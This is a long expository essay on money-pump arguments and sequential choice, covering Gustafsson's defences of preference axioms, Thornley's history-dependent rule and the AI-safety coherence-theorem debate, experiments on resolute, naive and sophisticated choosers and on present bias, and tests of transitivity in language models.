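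If Jay can protect himself only by giving up his cyclic preferences, that seems to count against them. Gustafsson accepts that revising the preferences defeats the pump, and he counts this as a success for the money-pump argument. He finds it implausible that making a plan constrains an agent by removing the ability to do otherwise, since people who plan to stay at home can still go out.

He also objects to both on the ground that a decision tree should show every choice the agent has. If Jay can rewrite his preferences or bind himself at the first offer, that is an extra option that the original tree left out. If we add it, the recruiter can make it cost more than the $25 fee. Jay will not pay that much to change himself, so the original pump still works on him.

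Revising preferences is more attractive for an agent whose preferences reverse than for one whose preferences are cyclic. A coupon holder who stops wanting the week 3 film keeps the ranking she had in week 1 and loses only the later ranking that conflicted with it. But her preferences no longer reverse, so she is not a counterexample to the claim that agents should not have preference reversals.

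The best defense of sticking to a plan is that some agents really are bound by their plans. A person of very settled habits may be unable to bring herself to break a resolution, so resolving to do something commits her without her giving anything up, as McClennen claimed. Gustafsson can grant that she is safe. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, and someone could have her preferences without her habits. Readers who doubt that principle will think he is now talking about a different person.

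### Caring about the plan itself

On the Second-Order Approach, a resolute agent may simply want to be steadfast. Jay still prefers C to A, but a preference about his preferences moves him to stick to his plan. Gustafsson replies that any wish strong enough to decide what Jay does belongs in his overall preferences, which are what the axioms of decision theory are about.

The Fine-Grained Approach treats whether Jay kept his plan as part of the outcome. At the last offer, he therefore chooses between "A, as planned" and "C, after breaking my plan". He prefers the first, even though he would take C over A if he had made no plan. He acts on his preference and also respects separability, because the two outcomes still open to him differ in a way he cares about.

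Gustafsson objects that Jay has no good reason to care about sticking to the plan. Jay made it to end up with A instead of A−, and by the last offer A− is no longer possible. Merely having decided to do something earlier gives him no reason to do it now.

Disliking exploitation doesn't give Jay a rational escape. In the standard pump, he has already swapped his way to B when the recruiter offers him A−. He prefers A− to B, but he might prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". Gustafsson calls this a concern with a sunk cost, since A is gone whichever Jay picks. In the upfront pump, Jay faces the fee at the first offer, before he has lost anything, so the sunk-cost objection seems not to apply. Gustafsson answers that if Jay declines the fee, nobody can pump him afterwards, so his dislike of being pumped won't affect his later choices and he will take B. Since Jay can foresee this, he should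 regard A as already lost when he considers the fee.

The argument's weak point is its claim about what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson allows that breaking a promise can make an outcome different for someone who minds breaking promises. But a promise, like a resolution, is a past event, and a person who keeps one often gets nothing she wants except having kept it. The difference may well be that a promise gives another person a claim on her and a resolution does not, but that is a view in ethics or about the nature of reasons, and many sensible people think they owe something to their own resolutions. The argument is therefore no longer only about consistency, since it restricts what agents may rationally prefer, and Gustafsson admits that this restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory.

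### When two outcomes are the same

The restriction matters for much more than resolute choice. If Jay may treat "A− when I could have kept A" as a separate outcome, he can refuse the upfront fee without violating any of his preferences. But then it is hard to see how any choice could violate them.

Expected utility theory rules out no behaviour if it is applied to whole histories, meaning everything that happens from the first choice to the end of the tree, with no limit on what the agent may value. Any agent, however erratic, maximises expected utility if it assigns a utility of 1 to each history in which it chooses, at every point, as it in fact would choose there, and 0 to every other history. For example, a man who goes round the cycle three times and pays at every turn maximises expected utility if he assigns 1 to histories in which he does exactly that and 0 to all others.

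If every outcome includes the tree it came from, a money pump also becomes impossible to build, because an exploiter has to offer the same thing at different points in a tree and can never do so.

Gustafsson therefore needs a rule for when to treat two outcomes as the same. His Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference is that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. If it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one could have kept A, then "A−" and "A− when I could have kept A" are the same outcome, and Jay's excuse fails.

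He tests the principle on a man who is choosing between staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. The man prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering. But if he can only stay at home or go mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem cyclic, but they aren't if staying at home when he could visit Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could go mountaineering. Gustafsson thinks the outcomes are different because only the second involves cowardice, which a person may rationally mind. The change of alternative would not be enough by itself to make them different.

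Without this detail, some cyclic preferences would escape the money pump. Suppose the man also prefers mountaineering to "home when the alternative is Rome". His preferences would then form a cycle, but nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is available then Rome is not the only alternative. The proper description of the outcome, however, is "home without being a coward". Gustafsson argues that someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering, so a pump is possible.

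The principle seems at first to have an absurd consequence. If the coffee drinker cares only about taste, she should arguably be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but not between one and three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

Most people will want some limit of this kind, because without one no behavior would count as inconsistent. But they need not accept Gustafsson's version. An observer could instead use evidence from outside the decision tree to work out which features of an outcome a particular agent cares about. This would leave room for an agent that does care about its plans, and whether an agent is inconsistent would depend on facts about that agent rather than on a general theory of what is worth wanting.

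### Options that an agent cannot rank

Every agent in the pumps discussed so far has had a definite view about each pair of options. The remaining interpretation of resoluteness matters most for agents who have no definite view about some pairs.

Suppose a graduate who cares about enjoyment and pay can become a clarinettist or a lawyer. The clarinet scores 10 for enjoyment and 2 for pay, and law scores 2 and 10. She has no exact view of how much enjoyment matters, so its weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to pay. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. At a weight of 0.4 the clarinet scores 5.2 and law 6.8, and at 0.6 the scores are reversed, so she prefers neither career to the other.

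She isn't indifferent either. If she were, a small raise for clarinettists would make her prefer the clarinet. But an extra unit of pay brings the clarinet to 5.8 at one end of the range and 7.2 at the other, and law is still better at the first end and worse at the second. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, the axiom of expected utility theory that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

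*Money-Pump Arguments* first considers a simple pump for such agents. The graduate has a place in an orchestra. She can keep it or go on to a second choice, between a job in law and the same orchestra place minus $100. She has a gap between the two options in that second choice, so neither would be irrational to choose. If she goes on and then takes the orchestra place, she has paid $100 for a place she already had.

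But nothing makes her do so. She might just as well choose law, and then the exploiter has only swapped one career for another. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump "non-forcing" and does not think it is a plausible way to exploit anyone.

### A rule about refused options

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposed a policy that removes even this vulnerability. The agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it already turned down. If the graduate gives up her free orchestra place, she will not later pay $100 to get it back, so she takes law. Sami Petersen developed a formal version of the idea later that year.

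The rule depends on history, so it resembles resolute choice, but it is much easier to carry out. Suppose that the graduate's preferences contain no cycles and don't change, and that chance plays no part in the tree. She can start by picking a plan whose outcome is no worse, by her own ranking, than any other outcome in the tree. Everything she could reach later was already reachable at the start, so she will never meet an option that she prefers to the one she planned on, and she can carry out the plan without acting against a preference.

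Jay has no best plan, because for every plan there is an outcome he would like better, and a well-designed decision tree will offer it to him at the wrong moment. The coupon holder can make a best plan, but her preferences change in week 3. Someone whose preferences reverse on learning how a chance event turned out can have similar trouble. The graduate only has to settle some choices that her preferences leave open, which she can do by remembering what she gave up.

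This is Gustafsson's sixth reading, the Conservative Approach, in which the agent follows a plan as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. He agrees that this doesn't involve choosing against one's preferences, and that an agent who merely happens to choose this way does not violate separability. The conflict with separability arises only if rationality is supposed to *require* choosing this way, and he doubts that it could. If the graduate has a preferential gap between law and the orchestra place with a $100 fee, and has already given up the free place, he cannot see why taking the place with the fee would be irrational.

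### A pump that forces a payment

Gustafsson concludes that the mistake must come earlier. If she went on and then paid the $100, at least one of her two choices was irrational, because she knowingly paid for what she could have kept. By separability it wasn't the second, so it was the first. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does afterwards, so going on would be irrational even if she then chose law. This suggests a general principle of precaution, that an agent should keep what she has if going on might lead her, by permissible steps, to the same thing minus a fee, and the other possible outcome is nothing she prefers.

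Precaution protects her from the simple pump, but it makes a forcing pump possible. She again has the orchestra place, and an exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestra, minus $100 | Hears offer 2 |
| 2 | Orchestra, minus $200 | Hears offer 3 |
| 3 | Law | Hears offer 4 |
| 4 | Law, minus $100 | Keeps the orchestra place for free |

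1. At offer 4 she has a gap, so she might do either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might lead to law minus $100, which is worse than law, and can't lead to anything she prefers to law. Precaution tells her to accept.
3. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between the orchestra minus $200 and law. That is another gap, so she might do either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might cost her $200 instead of $100, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the orchestra minus $100. So she pays $100, although by refusing everything she would have kept her place for free.

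Thornley's rule stops this pump too. If she refuses to pay $100, she will not later pay $200, and if she refuses law, she will not later accept law minus $100. She ends up with one of the two careers without paying anything.

The principle of precaution seems odd when applied to someone who knows that she follows such a rule. She is certain that she won't pay $200 at offer 2, yet Gustafsson's theory still requires her to pay $100 to avoid the possibility of doing so. He notices this difficulty and replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects, so it is just as good if she is certain. But that could equally be a reason to look for a faulty step in the argument.

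The best candidate is the assumption that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are themselves irrational. Gustafsson defends it by asking how a requirement on whole sequences could guide anyone, since people act one moment at a time. But Thornley's rule can guide an agent at each moment. An agent following it turns down the $200 fee at offer 2 because she has already turned down a smaller one. Gustafsson can object that the rule, if it is a requirement, violates separability, but then the argument for completeness depends on separability, which was in dispute from the start.

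It has other premises, including that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a small fee on one option leaves the gap open, so does some small fee on the other. This is true of the graduate and seems reasonable in general.

### Whether the rule fills the gap

Elga and Gustafsson also cite a forthcoming paper by Gustafsson that argues for completeness, this time with a behavioural money pump. If preferences are patterns in behaviour, an agent who follows Thornley's rule may have no gaps left in her preferences. After turning down the free orchestra place, the graduate reliably chooses law over the place with a fee, so an observer might well say that she prefers law.

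That description works within a single tree. If she ends with an outcome that is no worse than any other she could have reached, some complete ranking consistent with her existing preferences puts that outcome first. She therefore behaves as if she had filled in all the gaps in her preferences before the first offer.

The description fails when we compare trees. If we offer her a straight choice between law and the orchestra minus $100, with no earlier offer, she may take the orchestra. If she has already given up the free place, she takes law. An agent with one fixed and complete ranking of careers would not vary like this unless it was indifferent, and a slightly larger fee would show that it wasn't. Her behaviour still reveals the gap, but only when we compare more than one history.

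Much depends on whether the argument for completeness succeeds. Gustafsson concluded earlier, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. His book assumes completeness in its arguments for transitivity and continuity. Without completeness, he can still rule out preference cycles, including those with some steps of indifference, but he cannot establish all of expected utility theory. Some theories of ambiguity, such as Isaac Levi's and Truman Bewley's, also give agents incomplete preferences, so a money-pump argument against those theories has to rely on the pumps for completeness.

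### The debate over coherence theorems

Thornley replied that there are no "coherence theorems" of the kind AI safety researchers had often invoked for about fifteen years. The researchers wrote that these theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better for the agent.

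The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity ranks gambles by their expected utility. It doesn't cover what happens to agents who violate those axioms. Money-pump arguments connect violations to losses, but *There are no coherence theorems* points out that these arguments depend on substantive assumptions, which could be false. One assumption behind the money pump for completeness is that the agent will not follow a policy like Thornley's rule. Thornley thinks this assumption is probably false of advanced AI systems.

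One can build the theorem from one pump for cycles and another for gaps, but separability will then be among its premises. The theorem would cover only agents who choose separably and violate the axioms, so it would be narrower than the claim that Thornley attacked.

He also distinguishes the conclusion philosophers mostly draw from these pumps, that agents are rationally *required* to satisfy an axiom, from the usual conclusion in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy it. The second conclusion hardly depends on whether Gustafsson is right that a past refusal gives no reason for a present one. If training or competition pushes a system to stop losing money, the system could stop by remembering what it has refused, and the pump doesn't show that it would complete its preferences instead.

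Thornley's case is weaker for cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences can also protect itself with a history-dependent rule, but it must sometimes refuse what it prefers, as Jay's last offer shows. A system that did this reliably would be acting on something other than its pairwise preferences, and it is unclear in what sense it would still have them.

Economists had reached a more general version of Thornley's point two decades earlier. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they called maximal opportunism, because invulnerability alone is easy to achieve, for example by refusing every trade. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

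A simple case makes the claim easier to believe, though it is not their proof and covers only invulnerability. In it, a trader swaps jobs on a whim, even in circles, but keeps a list of every job he has held or refused and what it paid. He never accepts a job he could have had on better terms. No recruiter can therefore get him to pay for what he could have kept for free, even though his choices between jobs follow no order.

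Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) recovers the standard theory by adding two conditions to maximal opportunism. Together they imply that an agent's choices fit a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom. Anyone who defends those forms of consistency this way must also defend the two extra conditions, because the threat of exploitation does not justify them.

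## Experiments on how people choose in sequence

Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to carry out a plan they would now rather drop. Since the 1990s, economists have run experiments to test whether people actually do so, mostly with students, modest prizes and two-stage decision trees. The results conflict, with sophisticated choosers almost absent from one experiment and in the majority in another.

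### Finding the step where choices change

Consider again the woman with common-ratio preferences. Five problems lead from one of her two choices to the other.

1. She chooses between £30 and an 80% chance of £50.
2. She faces the same choice, but only if she first gets through a draw, which she has a 25% chance of doing.
3. The draw is the same, but she has to commit herself to one of the two options before it takes place.
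4. She chooses between two lotteries with two stages. Both begin with the draw. One then pays £30, and the other gives an 80% chance of £50.
5. She chooses between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £50.

Someone who takes the £30 in problem 1 but gambles in problem 5 must change her choice somewhere in between. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles, each of which rules out a change at one of the steps between these problems. They gave different problems to different groups of people and paid real money. The principle that failed was timing independence, which requires people to choose the same way whether they decide before the draw or after it.

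Choices therefore changed between problems 2 and 3. A money pump exploits this kind of reversal, although comparing groups cannot show how many individuals would reverse. The change also means that some people with such preferences are not resolute, because a resolute person would choose the same way in both problems.

In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso reached the same conclusion from people's preferences among three problems that differed only in when the uncertainty was resolved. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment that gave the same people several problems instead of comparing groups. The size of the probabilities mattered for the step from problem 4 to problem 5, where people have to multiply the probabilities of the two stages.

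### Risks already run

Comparing problem 1 with problem 2 tests separability, because they differ only in a draw that the person has already survived. In *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) gave 377 people at the University of Nottingham one paid task each. Those who reached the choice could take £8 for sure or an 80% chance of £14.

One group made this choice straight away. The second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, knowing that six of the squares would end the task with nothing. The third group had to pick six of the eight squares, one after another, knowing that one square would end it. Both the second and third groups had a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

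There were two opposing reasons to expect the survivors to choose differently. If people still care about risks they have survived, as Machina argued, those with common-ratio preferences should gamble more after the squares. But psychologists have found that good moods make people more cautious about serious risks, so someone who feels lucky to have survived might take the £8.

Neither effect appeared. About half of the people who reached the choice gambled, and the three groups did not differ significantly. If anything, survivors gambled slightly less than people who had faced no earlier risk.

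This is decent but not strong evidence for separability. Only 96 people survived the squares and 48 were in the group without them, so a difference of less than about 17 percentage points would probably not have reached significance. The two effects could also have cancelled out. Still, if many people were resolute, survivors should have gambled noticeably more, and they didn't.

Giving each person a single task was expensive but deliberate. An experimenter who sets many problems and pays for one at random has in effect built one large decision tree with an extra random draw. Assuming that people treat each problem in isolation is close to assuming separability, which the experiment was meant to test. Every experiment described below that sorts individuals into types has this weakness, because classifying one person takes many choices.

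### Twelve trees and an auction

Hey and Lotito tested 50 students at the University of York. They used three sets of four trees. In each set, one tree offered a direct choice between the two long-odds gambles, and another put the draw before the choice. The third was the common-ratio tree with its early exit, and the fourth offered all of that tree's gambles in a single choice. The largest prize was £150.

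The students worked in groups of five. They had 15 minutes per set to practise the trees and enter their bids, and then played all 12 trees for real. A ball drawn from a bag picked one tree, which the highest bidder in the group bought at the second-highest bid. She received what she had won in that tree. Because a winner's own bid does not affect the price she pays, the best bid is what the tree is worth to her. Hey and Lotito also fixed the draws so that students would reach the later choice points, a deception they admit to.

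For each student, they estimated a utility function, a weighting function (how far she over- or underweights probabilities) and how noisy her answers were. They then found which model best explained her 12 choices and 12 bids. The naive model fitted best for 25 students, the resolute model for 20 and the sophisticated model for 5. However, only people whose weighting of probabilities departs from expected utility theory can reveal their type. Of the 28 students whose weighting clearly did, 15 were naive, 12 were resolute and one was sophisticated.

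The best-fitting type may fit only slightly better than the others, though. Hey and Lotito give a formula that converts the fits into probabilities, assuming the three types are equally likely beforehand. Applying it to their published figures for subject 8, whom they classify as naive, gives a 34% probability for naive and 33% for each of the other types. The total for each type may still be roughly right, but an individual student's label can be very weak evidence of that student's type.

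### Dividing €40 in two stages

A simpler experiment in Rome had a different result. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, asked 71 people to solve 27 problems. In each problem, the participant divided €40 between Left and Right. A random draw picked one side, and she lost whatever she had put on the other. She then divided the remaining money between Left and Right again, and a second draw picked the part she won. She knew all the probabilities from the start, and at the end she was paid her winnings from one randomly chosen problem.

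The table gives the best choices for one set of preferences that violate expected utility theory. The chance of Left is 60% in the first draw and, if that draw goes Left, 80% in the second.

| Chooser | Puts on Left at first | Puts on Left again, if the draw goes Left |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Sophisticated | €23.64 | €16.31 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |

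At the second stage, the first three choosers put 69% of their remaining money on Left, because they consider only what can still happen. The resolute chooser puts 81% there, as she planned at the start. An experimenter can therefore identify the resolute chooser by the second division and distinguish the other three by the first.

The resolute model fitted best for 39 people, the sophisticated model for 16, the naive model for 9 and the myopic model for 7. These figures come from the paper's results table; its conclusion swaps the last two. Among the 35 people whose weighting of probabilities clearly departed from expected utility theory, 24 were resolute, 7 sophisticated, 2 naive and 2 myopic.

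Hey and Panaccione also tested whether each person's best model fitted significantly better than the other three. At the 5% level, it did for only 36 of the 71 people, of whom 22 were resolute, 6 sophisticated, 6 myopic and 2 naive. At the stricter 1% level, it did for only 22 people, 17 of them resolute.

Some individual cases are convincing. For subject 65, the resolute model had a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the observed choices) of about −92. The other three models scored between −118 and −124, which means the choices were many billions of times less likely under those models.

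Before the experiment, Hey and Panaccione also tested the method on simulated people whose type they knew. It correctly classified all the naive and resolute choosers and 97% of the sophisticated ones, but it misclassified 30% of the myopic ones, mostly as naive or resolute. These errors are too few to explain the 39 people classified as resolute, unless the sample contained far more myopic choosers than the results suggest. However, the simulation assumed that people have preferences of the kind the model describes.

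Even when people's choices clearly fit the resolute pattern, their motive remains unknown. Hey and Panaccione observed only how people divided the money, so some people in their resolute group may be like Machina's agent, who still cares about the risks she has run.

### When people don't know the odds

In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2016) replaced known probabilities with a transparent box in which a stream of air kept 4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow balls moving. The 58 participants, mostly undergraduates, could watch the box for as long as they liked but could not count the balls.

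Each of them made 60 pairs of decisions. They first divided a sum of tokens among the three colours, at exchange rates that varied from problem to problem. They then learned that the ball was not a particular colour, lost the tokens on that colour, and could divide the rest again between the other two. This news was hypothetical during the session, so that they would not learn the true proportions from repeated draws. At the end, a real draw from the box determined the payment for one problem.

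A resolute person keeps her original division of tokens between the two remaining colours. In Georgalos's worked example, a naive person who dislikes ambiguity moves tokens towards the less likely colour after the news. A sophisticated one starts with more on the less likely colour and later moves tokens towards the more likely one.

In the 2016 version, expected utility theory was an adequate description of 31 of the 58 people. Of the other 27, Georgalos classified 14 as sophisticated, 7 as naive and 6 as resolute. The 2020 version of *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* apparently uses the same 58 people. Its percentages correspond to 28 people who fit expected utility theory, 18 sophisticated, 9 naive and only 3 resolute. (Georgalos writes there that 5% of the people who depart from expected utility theory are dynamically consistent, but 3 out of 30 is 10%. The 5% is their share of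 the whole sample.)

Sophisticated choosers are the largest group in both versions, which is the opposite of what Hey and Lotito found. But the number of people classified as resolute fell by half from the earlier version to the later one, even though both use the same choices. The versions differ mainly in how they model errors. The earlier one treats the share of each colour in turn, and the later one treats all three together.

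Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, kept the two-stage design from Rome but showed the chances only as animated squares of two colours, whose proportions students had to judge by eye. They gave 35 problems to 58 students in Bari who could win money and to another 58 who could not. They did not fit a naive type. Their verbal description of "myopic" choice covers naive choosers, but their formula describes someone who treats each stage as the last.

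Expected utility was the best model for 33 of the paid students, resolute for 21, myopic for 3 and sophisticated for 1. Among the unpaid students, expected utility was best for 39, resolute for 14 and myopic for 5. Caferra and colleagues conclude that money makes people more attentive to ambiguity. But in groups this size, a difference between 21 and 14 resolute students could easily arise by chance.

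The fitting also seems flawed. The resolute model includes expected utility as a special case, so its best fit should be about as good or better. Yet for paid subject 12 its log-likelihood is −462, against −294 for expected utility. The resolute model's four parameter values are also identical for 18 of the 58 paid students, which suggests that the search stopped before it found the best fit. These shares should therefore get much less weight than those from the other experiments.

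### Why the counts disagree

The table leaves out everyone whose choices the researchers could adequately describe with expected utility theory. A dash means the researchers did not fit that type.

| Experiment | People | Myopic | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, known odds | 28 | – | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| Hey and Panaccione, known odds | 35 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 24 |
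| Georgalos, unknown odds, 2016 version | 27 | – | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Georgalos, unknown odds, 2020 version | 30 | – | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Caferra and colleagues, unknown odds, paid group | 25 | 3 | – | 1 | 21 |

Economic models of people whose preferences reverse usually assume that they are sophisticated. Only Georgalos's results support that assumption.

Noise is probably the most important reason for the disagreement. People answer 25 to 35% of repeated questions differently the second time, so if each answer has the same independent chance of being a slip, that chance is about 15 to 23%. A person with stable preferences would then seem to abandon her plan in a quarter to a third of cases, because stating the plan and carrying it out are two separate answers. Reversals are therefore informative only if they go mostly in the direction that a theory predicts, or are much more common than repeated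 questions would produce.

Researchers account for errors in people's choices by including them in their models, but the results then depend on how they model the errors, as Georgalos's two versions show. The results also depend on the default category for people whose choices are noisy. Georgalos counts people as following expected utility theory unless another model fits significantly better, so someone who answers carelessly may be classified as consistent. When he relaxed the test from the 1% to the 5% level, the number of people in the expected utility category fell from 28 to 23.

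Rules of thumb can also look like consistency. In the Rome experiment, a person might divide her money in proportion to the chances. If Left has a 60% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at the second, she puts 60% of the €40 on Left and later 80% of that amount on Left again. She has then put 48% of her money on an outcome with a 48% chance, even if she never thought about the second stage in advance. Hey and Panaccione point out that her choices can't be distinguished from those of an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of the money she wins.

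All these experiments also assume particular mathematical forms for people's preferences. If the assumed form is slightly wrong, the best-fitting type may be the one whose formula happens to compensate for the error. Hey and Lotito tried four combinations of utility and weighting functions and found only two students whose type might change under another combination. Georgalos found a similar mix of types when he replaced his model of ambiguity with a quite different one. But the alternatives all come from the same small family of theories, and people may not choose according to any of them.

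Time to think may also matter. The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito, who suspected that the compulsory 15 minutes with each set had given them time to work out a strategy and see that it was worth following. In Rome, people had to wait 45 seconds before confirming the first division and 15 seconds before confirming the second. Georgalos required only 10 seconds and found few resolute people. This fits their suspicion, but his task differed in many other ways. The students in Bari took about 25 minutes over 35 problems, and many were classified as resolute, though those figures are the least reliable. None of these studies tested the effect directly by varying the waiting time while keeping the task the same.

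People may also not have a fixed way of choosing. Someone might plan carefully when the screen shows the whole decision tree with its probabilities, but decide one step at a time when she has to guess the odds. The models assume that each person keeps one type throughout a session. None of these experiments gave the same people both kinds of task, so nobody knows whether a person who is resolute in one would be resolute in the other.

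### Asking the same people at two dates

Experiments on discounting concern preferences that are supposed to change with time, but in most of them participants answer all the questions on one day. This tests whether a person's preferences are stationary but not whether she will carry out her plans.

Halevy tested time consistency directly by comparing the choices the same people made in two sessions, four weeks apart. In the first session, they made two choices between a smaller payment and a larger one a week later. The smaller payment was immediate in the first choice and four weeks away in the second. When the four weeks had passed, they made the second choice again, with the smaller payment now immediate.

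At least half of the people were time-consistent. Three quarters of those had stationary preferences, as did about half of the inconsistent people. If exactly 50 in every 100 people are consistent, an experimenter who asked questions on a single day would wrongly suspect about 12 of the consistent people of inconsistency and miss 25 of the 50 inconsistent ones, so she would be wrong about more than a third of the sample.

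These figures also imply that at most about 25 people in 100 have ordinary present bias. Only that many are both inconsistent and non-stationary in their preferences, as a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with the same β every day would be. Another 25 are inconsistent even though their answers on the first day show no special weight on the present. Either their patience changed between the sessions, perhaps because their finances did, or they answered carelessly on one of the two days. These explanations are hard to separate with only two sessions. A third would help, since a lasting change in patience should still be present and a careless error should not.

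### Why money may not reveal discounting

Halevy's participants chose between sums of money, as people do in most such experiments. But a discount function applies to the utility people get at each time, and they get utility from money when they spend it, which may be long before or after they receive it.

Suppose a strongly present-biased man has $10 in his pocket and can receive either $10 today or $15 tomorrow. If he takes the $15, he can still spend $10 tonight, and tomorrow he will be $5 better off than if he had taken the $10. He should wait, however little he cares about tomorrow, and so should anyone who can borrow at a reasonable rate. The man's choice shows that he has some cash and can compare the two options, but not how he discounts the future.

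Paying participants in money can also make them look more present-biased than they are. A payment today is certain, while a later one depends on the experimenter keeping a promise and the participant remembering to collect the money. Someone who distrusts the promise may insist on immediate payment but care little whether a delayed payment comes in four weeks or five. Her answers would look like quasi-hyperbolic discounting even if she gave the present no special weight.

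Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, avoided both problems by using work instead of money. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, had to complete tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, on two dates a week apart. They divided the work between the dates in advance, then divided it again when the first date arrived. A random draw decided which division they had to carry out, so they had reason to take each one seriously. People can't save or borrow effort, so the work is unpleasant when they do it. Students had to take part on both dates anyway, so neither date required extra trust or an extra trip.

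The students assigned about 9% more work to the first date when they decided in advance than when they decided on the day. The researchers estimated an average β of about 0.9 for work. In a companion experiment with money, the estimate was about 0.97, which is close to no present bias. Experiments that use only money may therefore miss much of the inconsistency in how people treat the things they actually enjoy or dislike.

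### Demand for commitment

Augenblick and colleagues also offered their students a commitment that made it much more likely that the division they chose in advance would count, instead of the one they chose on the day. When the commitment was free, 59% took it, but very few would pay even 25 cents.

Accepting a free commitment is weak evidence of sophistication. A naive person expects to stick to her plan anyway, so she has little reason to refuse the commitment, and some people may have accepted it without much thought. But the students who accepted had also shown more present bias when they divided the work earlier. Naivety would not produce that link, because a naive person doesn't know she is biased, so at least some of the students seem to have foreseen their own bias.

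Their reluctance to pay to commit themselves is harder to interpret. It could mean that most people are naive or only faintly aware of their bias, or that the bias does them little harm. A person with a β of 0.9 puts off some tedious work from today to next week, and the freedom to change her plan may be worth more to her than avoiding the delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema tasks would not detect a bias this mild.

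The discounting pump would not earn much from it either. If δ is 1, an exploiter who gets a naive person to exchange a reward for a later one and back again can take at most 1 − β times the value of the sooner reward. For a reward worth 10 units, that is 5 units when β is 1/2, but only 1 unit when β is 0.9. To take that 1 unit, the exploiter must offer a later reward worth between 10 and about 11 units. If it were worth more, the person would no longer want to exchange it back.

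## Tests of language models on separate choices

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It is easier to test than a student in one respect, because a tester can ask it a question in a new session, where it has no record of earlier questions, and repeat this thousands of times. Most researchers who look for inconsistency in language models work this way and compare the answers afterwards. The method can reveal contradictory preferences and beliefs, but it is much less suited to showing how a model makes a sequence of choices, because each session contains only one question.

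### Cycles among gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, both now old. They used gambles that psychologists had designed to test whether people's preferences form cycles. One set runs from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, and each step gives up a little money for a slightly better chance. They asked 60,000 questions in total, using five sets of five gambles, both orders of every pair, six formats and ten random seeds for each model.

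A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers needed a definition of transitivity for probabilities. They used two:

- If the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time.
- The model answers as if it drew a complete ranking at random each time and followed it.

They then calculated 600 Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the answers support one of these definitions over a model that allows any pattern. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all from versions fine-tuned for conversation or instructions. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

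This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers pooled the answers from both orders of each pair. A model that always named the first gamble would seem to pick each gamble exactly half the time, and neither test would count that as a violation.

A model can also satisfy the second definition and still lose money. Suppose Jay, the job-seeker, draws a new ranking for each offer, and the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely. Each ranking is orderly, but he picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two times out of three each. If the small fee didn't affect his choices, he would make all three swaps in the standard pump with probability 8/27, or about 30%.

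Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, removed the effect of position before looking for cycles. Their 12 models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The transitivity test used 1,080 prompts for each model whose internal scores the researchers could read directly, and repeated sampling for most of the others. Four models scored 1 on an index where 1 means no cycles, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

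Position still had a large effect when the two portfolios were identical, with most models strongly favouring one letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since either answer leads to the same portfolio. But an exploiter would not correct for position and would instead list each swap in the position the model usually favours. This would probably work only for options that the model ranks almost equally, because every model chose correctly when one portfolio was clearly better.

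### Cycles among values

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent values, and that larger models' values are more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by improving one of the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of what makes A attractive. If it instead prefers B to A+, and also prefers A+ to A, its preferences form a cycle.

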